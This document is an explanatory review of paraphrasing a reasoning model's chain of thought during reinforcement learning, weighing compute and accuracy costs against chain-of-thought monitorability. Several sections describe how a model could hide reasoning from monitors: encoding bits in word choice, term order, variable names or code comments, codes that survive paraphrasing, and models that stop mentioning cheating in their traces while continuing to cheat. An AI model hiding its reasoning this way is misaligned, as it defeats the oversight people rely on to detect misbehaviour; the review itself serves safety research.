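# What it costs to paraphrase a model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning

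## How a paraphraser fits into the training of a reasoning model

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it gives an answer. One complete chain of thought is a trace. Reasoning models do better than models that answer directly, especially in mathematics, code and logic, as Schulz (2025) notes in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*. People can also monitor the chain of thought for misbehaviour, which can work far better than monitoring only the model's actions and outputs, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). Monitorability is how well a reader of the chain of thought can predict or detect what the model does.

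All of this depends on the words meaning roughly what they appear to mean. One proposal for keeping them that way is to use a paraphraser, a separate language model that rewords the reasoning while trying to preserve its meaning, and whose weights stay fixed during training. The reasoning model can then build only on the plain meaning of its text. But rewording takes computation and time, and it may damage some of the reasoning, so a developer would want to know how large these drawbacks are before adopting a paraphraser.

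### How reward on answers shapes the reasoning

Reasoning models acquire much of their skill through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) uses a trace from one such problem as an illustration. Sarah buys three notebooks at $4 each and two pens at $2 each, and the model has to find the total. The model in training, called the policy, makes many complete attempts, or rollouts. In one of them it might write that the notebooks cost $12, the pens add $4, and the total is $16. A program returns 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the successful rollouts more probable.

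For a question x with correct answer y, training pushes up the probability of y, summed over every trace z that the policy might write:

π(y | x) = Σ_z π(z | x) · π(y | x, z)

The first factor is the chance that the policy writes the trace z, and the second is the chance that it gives the right answer after writing z. Neither measures whether a person or another model can read z. A trace that ends in 16 earns the same reward whether it is written in plain English, private shorthand or gibberish.

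Sullivan and Koller prove that rewarding only a model's answers sets no upper limit on "language drift", the statistical divergence between human language and the model's output, whereas training the model to imitate a fixed set of examples does. The proof doesn't show that drift will happen in practice. They also trained three small models, of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on school word problems using both reinforcement learning and imitation, then had other models guess each final answer from part of the trace, without the question. Traces from reinforcement learning were harder to follow than traces from imitation for Llama and Gemma, but there was almost no difference for Qwen. Before training, Qwen already produced a correct answer about 61% of the time, compared with 8% for Llama and 3% for Gemma. Sullivan and Koller infer that drift occurs when a model learns new skills rather than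 when it refines old ones. The idea is plausible, but three small models and one dataset are weak evidence for it.

The evidence from larger models is mixed. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, examined 14 models and found that many often write text that people struggle to read, more so on harder questions. Accuracy fell sharply when a model received only the legible parts of its own reasoning, which suggests that the illegible parts help it reach the answer. Yet across repeated attempts at the same question, illegible traces led to correct answers about as often as legible ones. Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought*, report a more reassuring result, that current models have a strong default bias towards transparent reasoning and that overcoming it takes considerable training pressure.

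### What the paraphraser is meant to remove

The specific worry is encoded reasoning, in which features of the text carry reasoning that a reader would not recognise. Suppose that, in problems like Sarah's, the policy learned to write "pays" when more items remain to be added and "spends" when none do. A reader would treat the two verbs as synonyms, but for the policy, "Sarah pays $12 for the notebooks" would also indicate that the pens still have to be added. Paraphrasing the sentence keeps the $12 but may remove that extra information. It should also discourage the policy from drifting into visibly unreadable text, because a paraphraser that cannot follow the text will garble it and make the policy's answers worse. Paraphrasing is less likely to help when the ideas themselves are alien to human readers, since a faithful paraphrase would preserve them.

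Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning*, showed that a model can be taught to use a code like this. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo political questions with a short biography of the user. The model could infer the user's politics from the biography only by first working out the year of a particular election. They trained the model to open its answer with one of 18 bland introductions, each standing for a different election year. With the code, the model matched the user's politics 80% of the time, against 54% when it answered directly. Introductions chosen at random gave no such benefit, so the gain came from the code and not from the extra words. In two of the six training runs, the model failed to use the code accurately. The model learned the code from examples the researchers supplied, not from reward.

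"Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning" tested paraphrasing as a defence in its main experiment. An encoder, usually built on GPT-4, answered a question while hiding a random string of bits in the answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo then reworded the answer, and a decoder tried to recover the string. The paraphraser was deliberately a weaker model, because one able to read the hidden message might carry it over into the new wording. The encodings ranged from statistical watermarks to invented acronyms. Rewording almost always left fewer than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. That figure holds when the paraphraser reads the question and keeps only what is relevant to it, and when an evaluator penalises abnormal text that a paraphraser tends to copy, such as long made-up acronyms.

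Three bits distinguish eight possibilities. Picking out one of 18 election years takes a little over four bits, so at three bits per kilobyte, hiding a single year would take more than a kilobyte of text. A long trace of 100 kilobytes could still carry about 300 bits.

The experiment provides less evidence about how much paraphrasing hurts performance. On a set of mathematics questions, the reworded answers kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5-Turbo, but the judge rated how good the reasoning looked and ignored whether the final answer was correct. On general instructions, where wording matters more, paraphrasing lowered the scores by 8%. According to later work, the protection is incomplete because models trained against a paraphraser can learn encodings that survive paraphrasing.

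### Four places to put the paraphraser

Roger and Greenblatt reworded finished answers. A developer training a reasoning model has more options, and their effects on the "pays" habit would differ a good deal.

Step-wise paraphrasing interrupts the policy after each chunk, which is usually one or a few paragraphs of reasoning. In Sarah's problem, a chunk can be a single line. The policy writes that Sarah pays $12 for the notebooks, the paraphraser rewrites this as "The notebooks come to $12", and the new version replaces the original before the policy continues. The policy can't see its original wording when it writes its line about the pens. The paraphrase kept the $12 but not the reminder, so if the policy needs one, it has to state openly that the pens are still to be added. This happens in every rollout, and the reward still depends only on whether the answer is 16.

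Whole-trace paraphrasing rewords the reasoning once, after it is complete and before the policy writes its answer. By then, "pays" has already had its effect on the later steps, since the policy has gone on to the pens and reached the total. The rewording can block only hidden information passing from the trace to the answer. In a problem this easy, there is almost none to block, because the last line of the trace already states the total. The policy can reason without interruption, but this also leaves any code it uses intact while it reasons.

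A developer can also reword traces offline. One model writes traces for a large set of problems, the paraphraser rewords them, and a second model learns to imitate the results. Training one model on another's text is called distillation. The second model might receive Sarah's question followed by "The notebooks come to $12, the pens add $4, and that makes $16." The paraphraser's verbs don't depend on what remained to be added, so they contain no pattern to copy. The second model receives no reward during this training, and it later solves problems without a paraphraser.

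The remaining option is to train without a paraphraser and use one only at deployment, either on each chunk or once on the whole trace. If reinforcement learning had produced the "pays" habit, paraphrasing each chunk would break it, and the model might leave out the pens and answer $12. Schulz points out that this makes the arrangement useful as a test: if a model trained without a paraphraser performs just as well with one, there is some reason to think that it does not rely on encoded reasoning. A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret, because the model might have relied on a code or might simply do worse when the text no longer resembles its own writing. If ordinary training does produce codes, Schulz suggests training with one paraphraser and deploying with a very different one, in the hope that a code that survives the first will not survive the second.

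### Separate models for reasoning and answering

A more complex design, which Schulz credits to the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, divides the work among three networks. The "Mind" reads the question and writes the chain of thought. A frozen paraphraser rewords it in several ways. The "Mask" reads the question and one rewording, then writes the answer. Training then updates the Mind and the Mask based on the quality of the answer. For Sarah's problem, the Mind would do the sums, the paraphraser would reword them several ways, and the Mask would read one version and answer $16.

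The design trains two networks because, when the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, training on the answer can change the reasoning. A model penalised for mentioning cheating in its answers may also stop mentioning it in its trace while continuing to cheat. Separate weights prevent answer training from changing the reasoning in this way, and the paraphraser makes it difficult for the two networks to develop a private code. However, the Mind still reads its own unaltered words as it works, a weakness the design shares with whole-trace paraphrasing. The developer must also train two models instead of one.

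Part of the design has been tested with reinforcement learning. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested two remedies for the side effect, one of them a split into two models that they call "mind & face". The remedies improved both monitorability and task performance relative to regular training. Schulz considers an earlier version of this work only a partial demonstration of the three-network design.

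### The costs, and what researchers have tested

Schulz uses the term "monitorability tax" for the training efficiency or performance that a developer gives up to keep reasoning monitorable. The most direct way to measure this tax for a paraphraser is to train two policies on the same problems with the same number of rollouts, one with the paraphraser and one without, and compare their pass@1, the share of problems each solves in a single attempt.

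Paraphrasing adds computation because the paraphraser has to read each chunk and write a new one, and the policy then has to read the replacement. Language models read existing text in parallel (prefill) but write new text one token at a time (decoding), which is slower per token. A token is a word or part of a word. Paraphrasing can add proportionally more to the time than to the price. At October 2023 prices, Roger and Greenblatt estimated that having GPT-3.5-Turbo reword GPT-4's output would add 5% to the price. But GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote only twice as fast as GPT-4, so the same rewording would add 50% to the time.

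A paraphraser might also slow learning, so that the policy needs more rollouts to reach the same accuracy, or it might limit the accuracy the policy can ever reach. Comparing runs with and without a paraphraser at just one amount of training is not enough to distinguish these effects. The difference matters because more rollouts would overcome the problem only in the first case.

Sullivan and Koller offer a proof that any fixed limit on language drift lowers the best attainable reward. This is weaker evidence about paraphrasing a chain of thought than it sounds, because their measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning. People sometimes get sums wrong, so a policy whose error rate approaches zero diverges from them without limit, even if all its working is in ordinary English. Sullivan and Koller accept that the divergence can lie entirely in the answers, but argue that it still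 counts as drift. They have not tested the theorem experimentally, and it does not establish how much any particular limit would lower the reward.

Researchers have directly tested the offline placement, one of the four, by training a model on paraphrased reasoning traces from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They have also paraphrased the reasoning of already trained models partway through. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026), a GPT model paraphrased the first half of a trace and the model under test continued from there. Such experiments bear most directly on the deployment-only placement, because the models in them had no chance to adapt to a paraphraser.

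As of early October 2026, there appears to be no published reinforcement learning run that rewords the policy's own reasoning, either chunk by chunk or as a whole trace. Several experiments come close. Schulz describes one by Mathew and colleagues that trained two models against a paraphraser, but it studied secret messages between the models. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to the paraphraser instead of the reasoning model, rewarding it for removing hidden information and penalising it for destroying useful content. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) trains the policy with reward from a frozen monitor and a check on the outcome, but does not reword its text. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) cuts a trace off at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length and gives the policy extra reward if another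 model can finish the problem from there. This favours reasoning that a second model can use, but the policy still reads its own words unchanged.

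## Why rewording can damage mathematical and programming reasoning

Rewording can damage reasoning because the policy depends on more than the meaning of its trace, and because the paraphraser does not always preserve that meaning. Mathematics and code are especially vulnerable because changing a single character can make a right answer wrong.

### Four causes of lost accuracy

The most obvious cause is that the paraphraser changes the meaning. If it drops a minus sign or confuses two variables, the policy continues reasoning from an error it didn't make. A weaker paraphraser makes more of these mistakes and may limit what the policy can learn.

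The policy may also do worse because the reworded text no longer resembles its own. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of reasoning models that could tell a reworded trace from an untouched one with up to 99.6% accuracy. The models therefore process the two kinds of text differently, but this doesn't show that the difference hurts them. Other evidence suggests that unfamiliar text need not hurt much. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, gave a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, the opening part of traces by GPT-OSS-20B, a larger model from a different family. The small model solved more problems than it could alone. Useful steps in the borrowed text may have hidden some harm from its unfamiliar style, but any such harm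 was smaller than the benefit.

Rewording the question rather than the reasoning can also lower scores. *Magenta* (2026) reports accuracy on the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, before and after another model paraphrased every problem. An automated check looked for changes of meaning. One large model's accuracy fell from 90% to 86.7%, and a smaller model's fell from 80% to 70%. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so these drops are one and three problems. The models may also have seen the original questions during training, which would give the original wording an advantage that a policy's newly generated reasoning doesn't have.

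Some wording helps a model reason even though it carries no hidden message. A policy that writes "wait, let me check" is likely to check, and paraphrasing tends to remove such expressions of doubt. Bachmann and colleagues repeatedly restarted a model from different points in a trace to see how its chance of success changed. In one competition problem, the chance jumped when the model wrote the word "corresponding". They suspect that the word led the model to write down concrete values instead of continuing to calculate. A paraphraser could replace "corresponding" with a synonym and lose this effect.

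The remaining cause is the loss of encoded reasoning, which the safeguard is meant to remove. If a policy scores 80% with the help of a code and 75% without it, a developer who insists on readable reasoning should not count the five points as damage. But it can be hard to tell a code from ordinary shorthand. Schulz points out that long traces are expensive, so developers have an incentive to penalise length, which could push a policy towards an increasingly compressed private language. For Sarah's shopping problem, such a policy might write only "3n4 2p2 16". If the paraphraser garbles this, developers might disagree about whether it has removed a code or damaged legitimate shorthand.

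### Why the score does not identify the cause

All four causes show up as a wrong final answer. Paraphrasing can also turn wrong answers into right ones, for instance when the paraphraser corrects a slip. Suppose a policy solves 80 problems out of 100 without a paraphraser and 77 with one. The paraphraser might have broken three solutions, or it might have broken ten and rescued seven. *Correction and Corruption* (2026), a study of how language models introduce and remove errors when revising earlier work, recommends comparing outcomes item by item and reporting the rates of broken and rescued solutions separately. This would distinguish these cases, but it would not show why any solution broke.

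To find out why rewording damages reasoning, a developer would need further comparisons. People could check the paraphrases and discard any that change the meaning, and any remaining loss would then have another cause. The model being trained could reword its own text, which would keep the style familiar but might also preserve a hidden code. Restoring phrases like "wait, let me check" would test whether their absence matters. Any loss still unexplained could come from encoded reasoning or from something the developer hadn't considered.

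Training could reduce some of these losses more easily than others, depending on their cause. A policy trained with a paraphraser from the start can adapt to its style, learn to write less ambiguously, and learn to mark its checks with words that the paraphraser preserves. But it cannot prevent the paraphraser from occasionally misinterpreting a clear sentence.

### Where exact wording matters

A careless paraphrase is more likely to change the meaning of mathematical notation than of ordinary prose, where the surrounding sentences usually make the meaning clear. Dropping the parentheses from (−3)², which is 9, gives −3², which is −9. In a sequence, aₙ₊₁ is the next term, while aₙ + 1 is one more than the current term, and a paraphraser that writes formulas out in words can easily confuse the two. A wrong digit or a swapped variable name can be just as damaging.

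Rewording can also break code. In Python, indentation determines which lines a loop repeats. In a regular expression, which is a pattern for finding text, `\d+` requires at least one digit and `\d*` does not. A program will not find a file if the path is wrong by one letter. Even an error message can lose its value when reworded, because programmers often search for the exact text.

In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), erasing the chain of thought of open-weight reasoning models lowered their accuracy on mathematical benchmarks by 52 to 82 percentage points, while shuffling its sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. Shuffling individual tokens was about as harmful as erasing everything, even though some shuffled traces still contained the answer. The models therefore seem to depend much more on the local arrangement of tokens than on the order of sentences. However, shuffling tokens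 destroys the meaning as well as the wording, so the result does not show that a faithful paraphrase would do similar harm.

A fluent paraphrase can break a solution without looking wrong. Suppose the policy has to add up every positive integer n for which 3n − 5 ≤ 7. It adds 5 to both sides, divides by 3 and writes, "So n can be at most 4." The paraphraser changes this to "So n has to be below 4." The policy then adds 1, 2 and 3 and answers 6 instead of 10. The question is still in its context, so it could catch the error by checking that n = 4 gives 12 − 5 = 7. But the reworded line reads like a finished step, so little would prompt the policy to recheck it.

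Suppose the policy is debugging a function that should add the prices 12 and 4 but returns an empty list instead of 16. The code keeps a running sum in `total`, but the last line mistakenly returns `totals`, an otherwise unused list. The policy writes, "The loop works, but the function returns `totals`, which is still empty." The paraphraser changes this to, "The loop works, but the function returns the total while it is still empty." A reader would conclude from the new sentence that the function returns too early. If the policy reorders the lines but still returns `totals`, the function still produces an empty list and the rollout earns no reward.

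In both examples, the policy could recover by rereading the original problem. It could not do this for a result that exists only in its trace, such as a long intermediate calculation. With step-wise paraphrasing, the policy cannot see its earlier wording, so it would need some reason to suspect the result and would then have to redo the calculation.

### How small errors add up

Even a low error rate can be serious when a trace has many chunks. Suppose that each chunk gains an uncorrected error with probability e, that errors in different chunks are independent, and that one such error is enough to ruin the answer. A trace of n chunks then survives with probability

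(1 − e)ⁿ

If a trace has 60 chunks, an error rate of 0.5% per chunk leaves 74% of traces intact, and a rate of 0.05% leaves 97%. If the policy repairs 80% of the errors, the effective error rate falls from 0.5% to 0.1%, and the share of intact traces rises from 74% to 94%. The chunk count, error rates and repair rate are illustrative, not measurements.

Bachmann and colleagues note that reasoning models regularly write 128,000 tokens on difficult mathematics questions. At an assumed 200 tokens per chunk, that is 640 chunks.

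| Uncorrected errors per chunk | 60 chunks | 200 chunks | 640 chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 74% | 37% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 94% | 82% | 53% |
| 0.05% | 97% | 90% | 73% |

The table shows the share of traces that survive, not accuracy. A policy that solves 80% of problems without a paraphraser would solve about 59% at a survival rate of 74%, assuming that damage is equally likely on every problem and that every damaged trace fails.

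Errors probably cluster in traces with dense notation, so the independence assumption is doubtful. Suppose that nine traces in ten have no errors and the tenth has an error rate of 5% per chunk. The average is still 0.5%, but about 90% of 60-chunk traces would have no errors, instead of 74%. The simple formula thus underestimates the share of intact traces when errors cluster. However, the damaged traces would come mainly from symbol-heavy problems, which may be the ones a developer most wants the policy to learn.

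Chunks also differ in importance. Bachmann and colleagues conclude that most of the difficulty in competition mathematics lies in a few key steps. A paraphrasing error could ruin the solution if it falls in the one step that the policy rarely gets right, but may do no harm in an abandoned approach. Difficulty may be spread more evenly in code. The chance of success rose steadily in 73% of Qwen2.5-7B's successful traces on a coding benchmark, compared with 42% on the 2024 AIME.

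The policy may repair more or less than the assumed 80% of errors. Von Recum and colleagues inserted up to five wrong steps into traces for logic problems, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. The accuracy of QwQ-32B, one of the strongest models in the study, was 99.8% after one wrong step and 99.1% after five. The accuracy of the weakest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 63.4% to 45.6%. This suggests that a strong policy would repair well over 80% of errors, but the test was easier than recovering from a bad paraphrase. The researchers chose problems that every model had already solved. They also left the correct reasoning visible when they added the wrong steps, whereas a paraphraser replaces the correct line with a wrong one.

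### How often rewriting introduces errors

Von Recum and colleagues also made the closest measurement for reasoning traces. They instructed Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to reword traces while preserving every piece of information, then used GPT-5.1 to compare 100 pairs of original and reworded traces from each subject. GPT-5.1 rated the reasoning equivalent in 93% of mathematics traces, 92% of logic traces and 98% of science traces. When the researchers inspected the discrepancies, they found that science traces were easier to paraphrase because they mostly applied standard principles. Mathematics and logic traces contained more intricate arguments, and paraphrasing sometimes lost subtle details.

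If the mathematics traces had 60 chunks each, a failure rate of 7% would correspond to about 0.12% per chunk, with a statistical uncertainty of roughly 0.05% to 0.25% because there were only 100 traces. The judge may also have missed some errors and flagged harmless changes, and a loss of equivalence does not always lead to a wrong answer. The paraphraser in this test reworded everything up to a chosen point in one pass, and working chunk by chunk could give a different rate. There appears to be no published error rate for individual chunks or for traces about code.

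Researchers have more data on paraphrased mathematics questions. *FormInv* (2026) examined 129 groups of problems that GPT-4-Turbo had paraphrased for an existing benchmark. In one original problem, Alex weighs 2 pounds less than 4 times Grace's weight of 125 pounds, or 498 pounds. In the paraphrase, he weighs "twice as much less 2 than twice the doubled weight of Grace", which on a standard reading gives 998. An automated check that compares several models' answers flagged four bad groups. A manual check of 40 groups found four more, including Alex's. The automated check had missed these because the models still gave the expected answers. At least eight of the 129 groups, or 6%, therefore contained a faulty paraphrase. GPT-4o also answered three of the flagged problems correctly where other models failed. A strong policy might similarly guess what a garbled line was meant to say, and its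 score would then not show the damage.

Error rates are higher for more ambitious rewriting. *RePro* (2026) checked three existing methods for turning benchmark problems into variants with their own answers. The variants were correct for 80% to 87% of problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, and for 87% to 95% of the easier school problems in GSM8K. These methods have to produce a new answer as well as new wording, so a paraphraser would probably make fewer errors.

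*Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025) reports how often rewritten programs had syntax errors, which stop a program from running. In a sample of 100,000 programs, 0.73% had such errors after a language model rewrote them for style, and 0.46% did after another rewrite to make them self-contained. This suggests that errors don't necessarily accumulate with repeated rewriting. But the count excludes programs that run and do the wrong thing, such as one that returns `totals` instead of `total`.

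Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested repeated rewriting. They had 19 models edit documents from 52 professional fields and then reverse each edit, for 20 interactions in all. A perfect model would end with the original document. Even the three best models lost 25% of the content on average, mostly through rare but severe errors. Python was the main exception, and 17 of the 19 models left those files essentially intact.

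The tasks were much harder than paraphrasing, such as splitting a ledger into several files and merging them again. The models also edited the same document repeatedly, while a step-wise paraphraser normally rewords each chunk once. The experiment is more useful as a check on the compounding formula. Gemini 3.1 Pro preserved 96.8% of the content after one edit and its reversal. If it had lost the same proportion each time, it would have finished with 72%, but it finished with 81%. Most documents had fewer than ten possible edits, so the models had to repeat some, and the fragile material may have disappeared early. Short tests also didn't reliably predict long-test results. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both preserved about 91% after two interactions, but ended at 48% and 64%.

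### Copying formulas and code unchanged

The obvious remedy is to reword only the prose and copy formulas and code exactly. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes such a procedure for mathematics questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash paraphrased the questions under instructions to keep every number and formula unchanged. A program then compared the numbers in the two versions and requested another paraphrase if they did not match.

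In the debugging example, copying would preserve `totals` and prevent the misunderstanding. It would not protect the inequality from being changed, because the policy had written the condition in words. Changing "at most 4" to "below 4" keeps the same number, so the program would accept the paraphrase. Training with a paraphraser might teach a policy to write n ≤ 4 instead.

A policy can still hide information in anything the paraphraser copies unchanged. It can write 12 + 4 or 4 + 12, call an unknown x or n, and include or omit an unnecessary pair of brackets. Each free choice between two equally natural options can carry one bit, so five choices would be enough to encode one of Roger and Greenblatt's 18 election years. A 300-line program with five such choices per line could hold 1,500 bits. At 40 characters a line, the program would be about 12 kilobytes, and the same amount of reworded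 prose would carry only about 36 bits at the rate Roger and Greenblatt measured.

Code can also contain comments, which are notes in ordinary language that the computer ignores. If the paraphraser copies whole blocks of code, the policy can put any of its reasoning in the comments, where it won't be reworded. Reinforcement learning might even encourage this, since the paraphraser can't introduce mistakes by rewording text that it copies. The developer could have the paraphraser reword the comments and copy only the instructions, but this would still leave the names and the order of the lines unchanged.

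A conventional program could remove some of those choices by standardising the spacing, sorting the terms of a sum and renaming variables in a fixed order. Unlike a language model, it would apply the same rules every time. But it would have to rename each variable consistently throughout the trace and keep any names the task prescribes, such as a function that the tests call. Sorting can also be risky, because the order of operations sometimes affects a program's result.

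The exemption weakens the safeguard more when formulas and code make up more of the trace. Most of the reasoning for a word problem like Sarah's could be prose, but a long algebraic derivation might be almost entirely formulas, leaving the paraphraser little to reword except "therefore" and "substituting". Developers can also check answers automatically most easily in mathematics and code, so the paraphraser would reword the least in the areas best suited to reinforcement learning.

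## Experiments that reword reasoning while the model is still working

The simplest way to measure the accuracy lost to paraphrasing is to interrupt a trained model partway through a problem, reword what it has written so far and let it continue. This needs no further training, so researchers can try it on any model whose weights are public. The results apply most directly to paraphrasing at deployment.

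### An early test with short reasoning

The method predates today's reasoning models. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested a dialogue assistant with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, including school science, algebra and logic. A paraphraser reworded the first sentence of the assistant's reasoning, then the first two, and so on. Each time, the assistant continued from the paraphrase and chose an answer. The paraphraser did not see the question, which made it less likely to steer the reasoning towards the right answer.

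Paraphrasing hardly changed accuracy on almost all of the question sets, and Lanham and colleagues concluded that the benefit of reasoning did not come from its particular phrasing. But reasoning had little benefit on most of these sets. It raised accuracy from 28% to 43% on the algebra problems and by less than 5 points on six other sets, and lowered it on the last. Even if paraphrasing had made the reasoning worthless, most scores would have changed by only a few points.

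The traces also averaged four sentences. The model was trained on human judgements of its replies rather than by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so it did little of the long, self-correcting reasoning that paraphrasing might disrupt in a current model.

### The test on reasoning models

Von Recum and colleagues ran a much larger test on nine open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They kept only problems that all nine models had solved, which left 600 in competition mathematics, 231 in science and 326 in logic. The logic problems included tracking seven objects as people swap them and closing a series of brackets in the right order.

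For each problem, the researchers took a model's own correct trace and cut it at five points, after roughly 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of its length. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, reworded everything before the cut. If that text already included the final answer, the paraphraser had to leave the answer out. The original model then continued from the paraphrase. Each model wrote eight continuations from every cut, which came to 24,000 per model for the paraphrased mathematics traces alone.

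The main measure is majority robustness, the share of cases in which at least five of the eight continuations reach the right answer. This limits the influence of a few unlucky attempts but misses moderate declines, since a model that drops from eight right answers to five still counts as robust. The detailed results give the share of individual continuations that were right, which is closer to pass@1 and more useful for estimating how much rewording lowers accuracy.

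A model that solved a problem once may fail on another attempt even if nobody changes its reasoning, so an intervention does not cause all of the shortfall from 100%. The closest thing to a control is another intervention, in which Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote one ordinary next step and left the rest of the trace unchanged. The table below shows how many percentage points lower accuracy was after paraphrasing than after this single step. A negative number means the model did better after paraphrasing.

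| Model | Maths, cut at 10% | Maths, 50% | Maths, 90% | Science, 10% | Science, 50% | Science, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | −0.3 | 1.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 1.1 | −0.3 | −1.9 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 0.6 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6.0 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 11.5 | −1.7 | 0.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11.1 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 17.3 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
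| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 17.7 | 7.8 | 2.9 | 20.8 | 5.8 | 1.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 15.6 | 6.7 | 2.5 | 14.4 | 7.7 | 3.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 15.4 | 9.7 | 3.0 | 24.3 | 9.0 | 4.8 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 18.9 | 8.9 | 5.3 | 13.6 | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| Average | 9.5 | 4.8 | 2.2 | 11.6 | 3.5 | 1.8 |

Chance could easily explain a difference of a point or two, but not one of 10 or 20. Three models lost almost nothing, however much of the trace the paraphraser reworded. The other six lost between 6 and 24 points when it reworded only the first tenth, and much less when it reworded nearly all of the trace.

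Von Recum and colleagues found that larger models generally recover better from interruptions. But within the R1-Distill-Qwen family, paraphrasing reduced the accuracy of the 14B and 32B models more than that of the 1.5B model. The 1.5B model had less accuracy to lose, since it got only 85% of the mathematics continuations right after the ordinary step, compared with 99% for the two largest models.

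How a model learned to reason may matter more. The R1-Distill models learned by imitating traces from DeepSeek-R1, while QwQ-32B was trained with reinforcement learning. After an early paraphrase, QwQ-32B got 99% of the mathematics continuations right, while R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which is the same size, got 83%. If reinforcement learning makes a model less sensitive to wording, that would help a developer who paraphrases during reinforcement learning, because the model being trained would be more like QwQ-32B. But these models differ in many other ways, and nine models are too few to isolate the cause.

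Every original trace was correct, so paraphrasing could break solutions but never rescue a failed one, and the losses may overstate the net effect on a score. However, every problem was easy enough for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. QwQ may have been able to lose some ability without failing, and the same paraphrase might hurt it on problems near its limit.

### Which subjects suffered most

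Mathematics was not clearly more vulnerable to paraphrasing than science. At the earliest cut, science accuracy fell slightly more on average, and R1-Distill-Llama-8B dropped from 80% to 56% on science. Von Recum and colleagues say paraphrasing affected science and logic less than inserting irrelevant material did, though the effect was still noticeable for some models. This understates the damage early paraphrasing did in science, where average accuracy at the 10% cut was 77%, lower than after any of the other six interventions.

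This is evidence against the idea that changed meaning causes most of the loss. GPT-5.1 had rated the science paraphrases the most faithful, so if paraphrasing errors were the main cause, the loss on science should have been smaller.

The effect of the cut's position is also evidence that the loss probably has more to do with how the model continues than with lost information. A paraphraser that rewords 90% of a trace has about nine times as much text in which to make a mistake as one that rewords 10%, yet in mathematics the later cut reduced accuracy by less than a quarter as much. This comparison is less clean, because a late cut also leaves the model with less reasoning to do, and the paraphrase may already contain most of the solution.

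### More harmful than a false statement

The size of the loss can be judged by comparing it with the effects of the other interventions. Besides adding an ordinary step, von Recum and colleagues inserted a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, random characters, a Wikipedia paragraph, or the start of an unrelated chain of thought. Averaged over the nine models, the share of correct mathematics continuations was as follows:

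| Intervention | Cut at 10% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary next step | 96.0% | 97.3% | 98.5% |
| False mathematical fact | 96.1% | 97.2% | 98.1% |
| Wrong step | 95.3% | 97.0% | 98.1% |
| Random characters | 93.0% | 95.2% | 96.7% |
| Wikipedia paragraph | 90.7% | 91.9% | 92.3% |
| Unrelated reasoning | 86.2% | 91.3% | 93.5% |
| Paraphrase of everything so far | 86.5% | 92.4% | 96.3% |

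Inserting a false fact had almost no effect on scores, while an early paraphrase meant to preserve every detail lowered them by nearly ten points. The models often challenged the false facts, but a smooth paraphrase contains nothing so obvious to object to. One problem was to find a two-digit number such that putting a 5 in front of it gives 12 less than nine times the number. When the researchers inserted a made-up rule about multiplying by 9 into the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the model continued, "Wait, no, that's not quite right," and returned to the equation in the problem.

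The comparison is inexact because paraphrasing changes everything before the cut, while the other interventions change a single step. The averages also hide weaknesses in some models. EXAONE-Deep-32B, which paraphrasing barely affected, got only 49% of its continuations right after an early switch to unrelated reasoning. QwQ-32B did worst with Wikipedia text. Von Recum and colleagues call the drop from paraphrasing the most consistent of the seven interventions, and at the earliest cut paraphrasing did the most damage for five of the nine models. Later in the trace, irrelevant material did more damage on average.

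### The loss of doubt

They attribute the drop to the loss of phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". To test this, they had a language model label whether each of the 20 sentences after an interruption cast doubt on the earlier reasoning. In a separate check of 400 sentences, 94% of the labels were right.

About 15% of the sentences in untouched traces expressed doubt. The other interventions raised this rate for a few sentences before it returned to normal. Paraphrasing lowered it to about 7% in the paraphrases themselves, and it was still about 8% when the models resumed writing in their own words. The models had apparently picked up the paraphrases' more confident style.

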